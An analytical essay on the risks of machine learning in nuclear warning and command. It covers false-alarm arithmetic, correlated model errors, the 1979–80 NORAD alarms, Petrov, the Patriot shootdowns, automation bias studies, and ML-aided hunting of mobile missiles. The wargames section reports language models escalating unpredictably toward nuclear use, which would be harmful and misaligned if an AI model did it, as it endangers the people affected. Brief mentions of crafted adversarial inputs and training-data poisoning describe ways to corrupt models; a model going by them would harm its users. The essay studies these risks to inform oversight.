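Suppose a drone model with the same detection and false-alarm rates then examines the same vehicles. If its errors are independent of the satellite model's, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 real cases but only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so an alert from both models would be correct about 47 per cent of the time. If the drone model instead repeats half of the satellite model's false alarms, about 5,000 remain, and an alert from both models would be correct only about 1.8 per cent of the time.

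| In a million observations (invented numbers) | Real preparations | False alarms | Chance that the alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite model alone raises an alert | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Drone model agrees; its mistakes are independent | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Drone model agrees; it repeats half of the false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

The two kinds of double alert would look the same on an officer's screen. Even a small overlap between the models' false alarms would cause most of the loss in reliability. If the drone model repeated one in ten of the satellite model's false alarms, a double alert would be right about 8 per cent of the time.

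A common-cause failure occurs when one fault makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together. In the bridge example, the common cause is a set of training images without cranes. It could also be a general-purpose model that two suppliers have each adapted and sold under different names, or a blurred photograph that two quite different models both analyse. A fusion program can account for such overlaps only if someone has measured how often the models make the same mistake, and testers get few chances to measure this for rare events.

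The same arithmetic also supports using machine learning in warning systems. If the drone model's mistakes really were independent of the satellite model's, it would reject 99 per cent of the satellite model's false alarms, along with about five of the 95 real detections. A learned model could therefore be a valuable check on differently built systems, such as the older rule-based software. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, likewise thinks AI is most beneficial in narrow tasks, if designers provide human oversight and backup systems. However, a backup system helps little if the same inputs cause it to fail too.

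In a crisis, real preparations to fire are much more common than 1 in 10,000 observations. If the enemy were preparing to fire in 1 of every 100, a single alert from the satellite model would be right about 49 per cent of the time. But a crisis may also make the model less accurate. If unfamiliar scenes raised its false-alarm rate from 1 to 10 per cent, only about 9 per cent of its alerts would be right.

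An alert from a missile warning system rarely means an attack. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported that American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about their sensors in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Most concerned harmless launches, natural sources of heat or changes to the sensors. Officers held another 147 conferences because something they detected might have threatened North America. Four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none was an attack. Officers who confer several times a day learn that most alerts are harmless, but someone reading a finished intelligence summary has no similar record of false alarms to judge it against.

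### Why models get it wrong

No state has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so there are no recordings of one to train a model on. Engineers have to use test flights, space launches, exercises and simulations. A simulation contains its designers' assumptions about how an enemy would attack. If engineers train and test the model on the same simulator, a high score shows mainly that the model has learned the simulator. Older warning systems had a milder form of this problem. Hart and Goldwater describe a system that compared satellite readings with the heat signatures of previously observed Soviet missiles.

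Launcher images are easier to get, because armies hold parades and exercises. But a photograph of a raised launcher doesn't show whether its crew intends to fire. As SIPRI notes, software that is very good at calculating where a missile will land may still fail to infer an enemy's intentions.

War also changes what the sensors record, which can cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. A model trained on peacetime images may have to interpret smoke, wrecks, fresh camouflage and convoys on roads they never used before. Mishra and Reiner note that narrow AI systems often need retraining when their environment changes. During the first days of a war, there may be neither time to retrain a model nor reliable labels to train it on.

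Project Maven's software gives some idea of how large the effect can be. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while the software was right about 60 per cent of the time. In snow, the software's accuracy could drop below 30 per cent. These figures don't apply directly to missile launchers, which are bigger than tanks but rarer in training data, and the software has presumably improved since. But a good average can probably still hide conditions in which a model fails badly, and a war between nuclear powers would change conditions more than snow does, and less predictably.

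Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green describe two ways an enemy can cause errors on purpose in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). An attacker can craft an input that a neural network misidentifies with high confidence, or tamper with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. They knew of no complete solution to crafted inputs at the time, and in 2025 Saltini still considered the defences against attacks on AI systems inadequate. Laboratory results may overstate the danger to satellite surveillance, because a trick that works on a digital image has to survive changes in light, weather and camera angle outdoors. But an army largely controls what a satellite sees on its own territory, which could make such tricks easier to carry out.

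Entanglement also makes ordinary deception riskier. An army might put out dummy launchers to make its enemy waste conventional missiles on them. If the enemy's model mistakes the dummies for real launchers, the deception has worked, but the enemy's nuclear command may now believe that dozens of dual-capable missiles are in the field. Shanahan adds that a state could use language models to produce disinformation aimed at the indicators its rival monitors for strategic warning, or fake a recording of a leader.

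Ideally, people could use the confidence score to spot such cases. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the labels it scores at 0.9 turn out to be correct. But a model that is well calibrated in a test can give misleading scores in use. Suppose engineers test the satellite model from the invented example on a set of images in which half show real preparations. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, 99 per cent of its alerts would be right. In the field, where only 1 image in 10,000 shows a real preparation, only 0.9 per cent of its alerts would be right. If the fusion program treats scores calibrated in the test as probabilities in the field, the probabilities it passes on will be far too high.

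Finally, a model may produce something with no basis in its input. Saltini writes that the same weakness, often called hallucination, can lead a chatbot to make up a historical event and a vision model to detect an object that isn't there. A language model that summarises launcher reports might therefore add a number or a place name, as well as drop the word "probable". SIPRI points out that the layout and phrasing of a system's output could influence leaders' decisions even if the system recommends nothing.

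It is well established that these weaknesses exist, but much harder to say how often they cause serious errors in military intelligence, because the armed forces publish little about how their models perform and even less about their mistakes.

### Language models in wargames

An officer who receives the false launcher report might also ask a language model what to do about it. The best-known early evidence on how such models handle a crisis is a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In the study, language models ran eight fictional countries and chose from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The simulated countries tended to fall into arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons.

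Later accounts have made Rivera's study sound more conclusive than it is. Saltini mentions a model that gave world peace as its reason for moving towards nuclear war. That model was a raw version of GPT-4, without the safety training that OpenAI had given its public chatbot, so its answer is weak evidence about the models a headquarters would use. No people played in Rivera's simulation, so it can't support SIPRI's statement that the models often chose more escalatory options than human participants did.

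*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with language models simulating the same teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The humans and the models broadly agreed, but they differed significantly in individual actions, and the results also depended on which model the researchers used and how they set up the task. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a language model to predict how a particular foreign leader would behave.

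Both studies tested models that are now old, so they can't show how aggressive today's models are. They also let the models choose, whereas in a military staff people would decide. Their more lasting finding is that small changes in set-up can alter a model's advice. SIPRI suggests that the models might have escalated because of biased training data, or because they lack human empathy and any taboo on nuclear weapons, but acknowledges that they are too opaque for anyone to know. In the bridge example, a staff that asked a model for options would be relying on such advice after giving the model facts that were already wrong.

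### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Computers gave American nuclear commanders false reports long before machine learning. On 9 November 1979, the same huge Soviet missile attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command center, and Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. According to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), the displays matched an all-out attack, and this didn't seem to be a local glitch.

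All these screens depended on the same computers at NORAD. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, traced the alarm to test data that had entered the live warning system by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation got onto the live displays in a way nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. The press reported at the time that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls a distortion.

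NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that bomber crews boarded their aircraft and that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles. A later National Security Archive posting says NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after the warning appeared, so the exact sequence is unclear. Sensor data unaffected by the simulation exposed the error.

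The alarm of 3 June 1980 had a different cause. At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles too.

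NORAD constantly sent a message to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. The chip was in the equipment that prepared messages for sending, and the sensors and the computers that analysed their data were working properly.

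Hart and Goldwater report three clues that led officers to reject the warning within minutes. The missile counts followed no pattern that a real attack would produce. Different command posts were receiving different numbers. Most importantly, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received data directly from the warning satellites and from a radar that scanned for submarine-launched missiles, and neither had detected anything. Still, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no threat, because the procedure was already running.

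Three days later, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning came back. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that some bomber crews had again started their engines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

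One of these alarms seems to have nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, recounts that an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning and told him that 250 Soviet missiles were coming. In a second call, the aide raised the number to 2,200. About a minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, the aide called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, but Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits November.

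People who examined the alarms disagreed about how dangerous they were. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had to approve every further step and had judged the data correctly. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements are defensible, since nobody was about to launch a missile, but crews were starting bombers and Soviet officers might have noticed. The senators also wondered whether the command posts could have coped with a real attack if stray data had preceded it.

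The repairs dealt with these particular faults. The Air Force spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software. NORAD changed the format of its line-check message and installed a display of its outgoing messages, because until then its staff couldn't see what the other command posts received. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

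A machine-learning error would probably be harder to recognise than the erroneous twos of June 1980. A model trained on realistic launches tends to make realistic mistakes, and every headquarters connected to it would receive the same one. Officers would then lose two of their three clues, the nonsensical pattern and the conflicting screens. The alarm of November 1979 is the closer parallel, since the false attack was coherent and appeared everywhere at once. In both years, officers caught the error by comparing the warning with data from outside the faulty system, and this third clue would matter most if a learned model failed.

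### What a second kind of sensor can and can't catch

The Pentagon's guidance that satellites and radar should confirm the same launch helps guard against many of these errors, because different things usually trigger false alarms in each. A forest fire gives off heat but doesn't climb through the sky, so a radar won't track it. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and an impact. An infrared satellite wouldn't have detected a missile motor burning at the supposed launch site. When errors have unrelated physical causes, they seldom coincide, so agreement between the sensors is strong evidence of a launch.

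Much of that protection disappears if the reports pass through the same software before anyone compares them. In June 1980 the warning was false even though every sensor was right. A machine-learning program that combines sensor reports could cause a similar failure by matching a heat source with an unrelated radar track, showing officers a confirmed missile where there was none. Separate programs for the satellite and the radar could also fail together if engineers had trained both on the same simulated attacks. If a satellite alert automatically made the radar software more sensitive in that part of the sky, the radar would be more likely to "confirm" whatever the satellite had reported.

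Designers can keep the sensors independent by having different teams build the software for each, keeping rule-based processing for one of them, and giving command posts a direct feed that bypasses the fusion program, like the one Strategic Air Command had in 1980. SIPRI's suggestion that military users cross-check information from several sources and systems also depends on this independence. Keeping the sensors independent costs money and conflicts with the plan to connect every sensor to every commander, because that plan encourages the services to process their data with common tools.

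Even complete separation between satellite and radar would not have helped with the six trucks at the bridge, because the two-sensor rule applies to missiles in flight. Launchers preparing to fire produce no plume and no radar track, so the warning sensors would detect nothing whether or not the report was true. Someone would have to go back to the original photograph to expose the mistake, or find another kind of evidence, such as intercepted radio messages between the engineers. More satellite passes would help only if a different model or a person examined the pictures, because the first model would go on labelling the cranes as launchers.

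## Whether human review catches the errors

An analyst who opened the satellite photograph of the bridge would probably have recognised the cranes. Nobody opened it, although one officer summarised the reports and several others read the summary. A final human decision corrects a machine's error only if someone in the chain can notice it. That person needs time to check, information that doesn't come from the same machine, some understanding of what the machine's output means, and the authority to reject it.

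### How reviewers lose the means to check

If one analyst has to check 400 alerts in a ten-hour shift, each alert gets 90 seconds. If a new model then finds twice as many possible launchers and the headquarters doesn't add an analyst, the time falls to 45 seconds, even though nobody has ordered a faster review. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) examines how decision-support systems increase the scale and speed of targeting and how they shape people's responses to a recommendation.

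Independent information tends to disappear as a report moves up. The analyst can open the photograph, but the nuclear headquarters receives only a sentence about six launchers. If an officer there asks a colleague to confirm it, the colleague may only look at the same fused map.

Officers at that level may also not understand the output. A confidence score of 0.91 means little to someone who doesn't know how often such alerts are right. A conversational system may make this worse. SIPRI warns that people may easily overestimate what a system can do when they can question it in ordinary language.

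An officer may have the authority to reject an alert and still pass it on, because his superiors would blame him much more for a missed launcher than for a wasted drone flight. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that procedures can also require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The paper discusses Lavender, a program that Israel used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to decide on each target. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If so, the most important human judgement was the commanders' choice of that level, made before any operator reviewed a name.

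Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the same shift more generally, in which AI moves parts of the judgement deeper into the system while people still make the final choice. SIPRI thinks this shift matters more for nuclear escalation than removing people entirely.

### Describing, predicting and recommending

The type of output also affects how much a reviewer can do. SIPRI divides decision-support systems into descriptive systems, which organise information about a situation, predictive systems, which estimate what may happen next, and prescriptive systems, which recommend an action. In the bridge example, "there are six launchers at the bridge" is a description, "the brigade will fire tonight" is a prediction, and "disperse the bombers" is a recommendation.

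A reviewer can check the description against the photograph to see whether the vehicles are launchers, but no photograph can settle the prediction, because the enemy commander may not have decided yet or may be raising his launchers as a bluff. Even afterwards it's hard to know whether the prediction was right. If the brigade doesn't fire, the model may have been wrong, or the commander may have changed his mind when he noticed the bombers dispersing. A staff can therefore build a reliable record of how well a model detects launchers, but not of how well it infers intent.

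SIPRI describes this as the difference between puzzles, which more data can solve, and mysteries, such as a government's resolve. Human analysts struggle with mysteries too, so a model's poor record on them wouldn't by itself be a reason to prefer the analyst. But an analyst usually makes clear that a view about intent is a judgement, and colleagues can ask what it is based on.

A recommendation is even harder to check, because it depends on a description, a prediction and a judgment about which risks are worth taking. An officer who receives three ranked options may compare them carefully without noticing that all three rely on cranes misidentified as launchers, or that the list omits the option to wait. Horowitz and colleagues worried in 2019 that automated systems could narrow leaders' options like this and make escalation harder to manage.

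The three functions are harder to separate in practice than in theory. The model at the bridge was supposed to describe what it detected, but its label was "mobile launchers preparing to fire", and "preparing to fire" is a prediction. A buyer who approved the model as a harmless descriptive tool could easily miss this.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can lead someone to act on a false alert (an error of commission) or to miss a real danger because no alert appeared (an error of omission).

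In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested, and whether its advice was right.

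Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time when they had the chance. With an AI adviser, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer an estimated 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they become more discerning with a lot more. Telling people that the algorithm had been extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

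These figures measure how much people relied on advice, which isn't the same as bias, because some participants changed a wrong answer to a right one. In the practice rounds, participants were right only about 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. The fall at the top of the curve is also based on fairly few people, since three-quarters of the participants scored in roughly the bottom third of the knowledge scale.

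Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring bias itself, and did so with future officers. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the young public 18.2 per cent. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, don't overlap. (The raw rates in the study, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower because they also count rounds in which the AI was right.)

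The cadets were also better at judging when to take advice. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain this but say they can't prove it. The public group took the test three years earlier, and the cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission.

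How much an error rate of 8 per cent matters depends on the number of false alerts. In the invented example from the previous section, the satellite model raised 9,999 false alarms and 95 correct ones. If reviewers accepted 8.3 per cent of the false alarms and all the correct ones, about 830 false alarms would remain, and an alert that had passed review would be right only about 10 per cent of the time. That is far better than 0.9 per cent without review, but it wouldn't justify telling a nuclear commander that "an analyst has confirmed" six launchers.

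Better software might not improve human review. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's 2016 survey of earlier research, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen a model be right 999 times in a row has little reason to look closely at the thousandth case. Nuclear and AI specialists who met in Washington in February 2025 also worried that people who rely on machines gradually lose the skill to work without them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

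### When people distrust a correct machine

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because the study counts people as rejecting advice whenever they keep their first answer, and it analyses about as many rounds as one would expect if it included those where that answer already matched the algorithm's. Kahn and colleagues also say that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

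Stronger evidence comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. It used a realistic replica of a military AI system for selecting targets in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the system's output reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully.

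Explanations don't always help, though. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made people more likely to misplace their trust, especially if they knew little about AI.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked participants in simulated battles to decide whether to shoot, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. In simple situations where people trusted their own eyes, the labels had no significant effect on their choices. But an officer in a missile-warning centre can't see a launch directly and knows about it only through sensors and software.

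Human reviewers can make a deadly mistake by distrusting a system that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on its own mistaken judgement. Something similar could happen in nuclear command if monitoring software correctly traced a satellite link's failure to a broken component, but officers who expected an attack refused to believe it.

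The Israeli results might suggest that leaders would be very sceptical of a machine that pointed towards nuclear war. That seems plausible for the decision to launch, but less so for the smaller steps before it, such as passing on an alert or moving a few bombers, because each feels cautious and easy to reverse. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment with officers who handle nuclear warnings.

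### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the soldiers believed they were the target. On 2 April the Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a battery shot it down, killing the pilot.

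The soldiers who fired at the Tornado had a second check. Patriot batteries send out a coded radio signal, and friendly aircraft reply automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the software's mistake.

British investigators found that the soldiers had about a minute to decide. They had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system, and their battery lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace. The investigators also thought that if the soldiers had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

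Horowitz and Kahn describe the two incidents as a complicated cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and established practice favoured the automated settings. The soldiers who fired at the Tornado had the formal authority to hold fire, but they had little time and no independent information, and their training gave them no reason to doubt the machine.

The Patriot software followed rules written by people, so this kind of failure doesn't require machine learning. The incidents also can't show how often such failures happen, because a crew that correctly ignores a false classification attracts much less attention. Officers assessing a nuclear warning would normally have more time and more sensors than the Patriot battery had, but a missile from a nearby submarine could remove much of that advantage.

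### Stanislav Petrov in 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer showed the United States launching one intercontinental missile, then four more. Relations were very tense, as Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov decided the warning was false. SIPRI writes that he chose not to report it, but by his own account he telephoned his superiors and told them the system had malfunctioned. The usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

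Petrov later gave several reasons for his doubt. He thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. The satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radars had also detected no missiles, although they couldn't have in the first minutes after a launch. Even so, he said he had been far from certain.

Petrov's case is good evidence that a person can reject a machine's warning under extreme pressure. It doesn't prove that he prevented a nuclear war, because the decision to launch wasn't his, and the officers above him might also have rejected the warning or waited for radar to confirm it. One success also doesn't show how often other officers in his position would have done the same.

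His best argument was also less reliable than it seems in hindsight. It assumed that an American attack would be large, so it would have misled him if the United States had launched a small one. It would not have helped at NORAD in November 1979, when the screens showed a huge false attack that looked the way an officer would expect a real one to look.

SIPRI uses Petrov to argue that AI, at least for now, lacks the human ability to doubt. But a programmer could write a rule that flags any attack of only five missiles as suspect. The harder problem is that nobody can list in advance every clue that might expose a false alarm, and Petrov's instructions hadn't told him to look for the one he noticed.

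### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

If software processes a warning faster, leaders could use the minutes it saves to look for such clues. Suppose that a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need 10 minutes to detect and assess it, and the armed forces need 8 minutes to transmit an order and launch. The president then has 12 minutes to decide. If software cuts the assessment to 6 minutes, he has 16. (Apart from the flight time, these numbers are invented.)

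The president gains those four minutes only if his advisers don't ask for a decision sooner. Participants in the Washington workshop feared that fast analysis might encourage fast decisions and so speed up the conflict. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that people have less time to deliberate when recommendations arrive faster than they can question them.

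The effect could be quite different if a submarine's missile arrived in only 15 minutes. The slower procedure would leave the president no time to launch before the missile landed, and the faster one would leave a single minute. Software would then have made launch under attack possible, but there would be no time to check the software's work. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether one worries more about losing the missiles or about launching them by mistake.

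A state that plans to absorb an attack before it responds has no such deadline. SIPRI contrasts the United States and Russia, which keep some nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes, with France, which doesn't plan to launch on warning. India and China have both promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and in peacetime they usually store warheads apart from launchers, which also slows a launch. But India and Pakistan are neighbours, so missiles between them would arrive sooner and increase the pressure to respond. If China adopted launch under attack, as Acton thought it might, it would face the same problem as the United States.

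A missile's flight time is fixed, but in a conventional war each side can respond to the other's speed by moving faster itself. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, got information to senior American commanders in the war with Iran within minutes, when it had once taken hours or days. An enemy facing such a system might move its launchers sooner or let junior officers decide when to fire. The side with the system would then have to act even faster to hit the launchers before they moved. Both sides would have less time to work out whether a strike on a shared radar was the start of a nuclear attack.

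SIPRI suggests requiring several people to approve at critical points before any use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, Russia and France, the president alone can order a nuclear strike, while in China a group may have to agree. Adding people would catch more errors only if some of them had different information, because officials who all read the same false summary might just make each other more confident.

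Participants in the Washington workshop also noted that governments can gain time to decide without AI, for example by changing their nuclear doctrine. If the United States gave up launch under attack, its president could have hours to examine a warning, more time than any improvement in software could provide. A government that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike will find giving up this option much harder to accept. Horowitz and colleagues expect such governments to be the most willing to use risky forms of automation. Officers serving these governments would also have the least time to check the results.

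## Machine learning that helps conventional forces find nuclear ones

If the other side's surveillance works well, a government may also doubt that its nuclear weapons would survive. In the bridge example, a model mistook six cranes for missile launchers. If they had been launchers, the army would have found a legitimate conventional target. But the enemy would have learned that it could no longer hide its missiles, and might have wondered how many of its nuclear missiles the same satellites and software could find.

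Armed forces have conventional reasons to hunt for mobile missiles. According to the Mitchell Institute's *Countering Mobile Missiles*, these missiles pose a "unique threat" in a regional war that calls for advanced technology. The United States has mobile launchers of its own, and Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, writes that it is uncertain whether the Army's and Marine Corps's new ones could survive against China's forces. The United States and China are both investing heavily in satellites for conventional war. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that this could still make their adversaries worry about their own nuclear forces.

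### Following one launcher

A mobile missile sits on a heavy vehicle that also raises and fires it. Its main protection is that the enemy doesn't know where it is, and the area the enemy must search grows quickly once the vehicle leaves its garrison. At 40 kilometres an hour, the vehicle could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres after one hour and about 45,000 after three, which is more than the area of Switzerland. The road network rules out much of that area, but tunnels and forests offer places to hide.

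The attacker therefore has to look often. Satellites with cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and Fetter and Sankaran estimate that places on land have both for about 30 per cent of all hours. They checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that conditions would have allowed satellite photography of all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

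Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but they have been very expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a fleet of 21 that would have cost between $66 billion and $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. That fleet could have produced detailed images of a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites.

The Finnish company ICEYE now builds much smaller radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, whereas each additional satellite in the 2007 study would have cost about $1 billion. A small satellite can survey only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit, so a hundred of them would cost nearly as much as one large satellite and cover a similar area. But the hundred small ones would pass overhead more often. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands could watch the Earth's surface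 persistently. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald simulated radar satellites tracking mobile missiles and concluded that the task would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars.

Machine learning matters most for recognising the launcher in a constant stream of radar images, but the model would have to be extraordinarily accurate. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a model which mistakes only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher. They also describe an experimental US Air Force program trained on data from a sensor viewing a single missile at an angle. When testers gave it data on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right 25 per cent of the time but reported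 a success rate of 90 per cent.

The owner can make recognition harder by building fake launchers or by making real ones look ordinary. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in what looked like a common articulated lorry. Even with the sharpest satellite images, an analyst couldn't have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. An army also has little reason to show its best disguises during peacetime exercises, so the attacker may have no images of them to train its model on before the war. The owner doesn't need to know which model the attacker uses, either. Fetter and Sankaran cite research in which images designed to fool one neural network also fooled others that different teams had developed independently.

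Finally, the attacker has to hit the launcher before it moves away. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 35 square kilometres if the weapon arrives five minutes after the last sighting, and within about 1,250 square kilometres if it arrives after 30 minutes. An attacker with many nuclear warheads might try to destroy everything in that area. A conventional warhead destroys a much smaller area, so a conventional attack requires someone to track the launcher almost until impact and redirect the weapon in flight.

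An attacker has to succeed at each of these steps. If he finds 95 per cent of the launchers, recognises 95 per cent of those he finds, keeps track of 95 per cent of those he recognises and hits 95 per cent of those he tracks, he destroys only about 81 per cent of the total. To destroy 95 per cent, he would need to succeed nearly 99 per cent of the time at each step, and a better recognition model would improve only one of the four.

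### Submarines and mobile command posts

Submarines are much harder to find than launchers. An American submarine carrying nuclear missiles can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still be within range of Russia. Fetter and Sankaran imagine a magnetic sensor, far better than existing ones, that could reliably detect a submarine five kilometres away. To search the whole patrol area once a day, a navy would need about 10,000 drones carrying this sensor in the air at all times, roughly as many as there are airliners in flight. Machine learning might pick out a faint signal from background noise, but it would still need data from sensors that nobody has deployed.

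Submarines are hardest to detect in the open ocean, but a navy could put such sensors across a narrow passage, such as the Luzon Strait between Taiwan and the Philippines, and detect submarines as they went through. To follow one afterwards, the navy would need an underwater drone with the speed and endurance of a nuclear-powered submarine, and the submarine could release hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys.

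Mobile command posts have a different weakness, because they have to communicate. Groups of small satellites can locate a radio transmitter by comparing the signals they receive, so a command post with a distinctive signal could reveal its location. To reduce this risk, it can use landlines or very short transmissions. Its owner could also set up hundreds of decoy transmitters, and Fetter and Sankaran expect generative AI to help by making fake signals that are hard to tell from real ones.

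### One hundred launchers

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. If the attacker's chance against each launcher rises to 99 per cent, one launcher survives on average, and the chance that none survives is about 37 per cent.

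A model that performs very well by ordinary standards would still leave its owner facing retaliation. But raising its success rate from 95 to 99 per cent makes complete success about 60 times as likely. The country with the launchers can't measure its rival's success rate precisely enough to distinguish between the two, although the difference matters greatly for its security.

The assumption of independence probably fails too. All the launchers may share the same radio equipment or habits, so an attacker who learns to find one can find them all. A single good disguise could also hide most of them. Suppose the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of understanding the enemy's disguises. If he understands them, he has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher; if he doesn't, his chance is only 59 per cent. His average success rate is still 95 per cent, with five launchers surviving on average.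 But his chance of destroying them all rises from 0.6 per cent to about 33 per cent, and he also has a 10 per cent chance of leaving about 41 intact.

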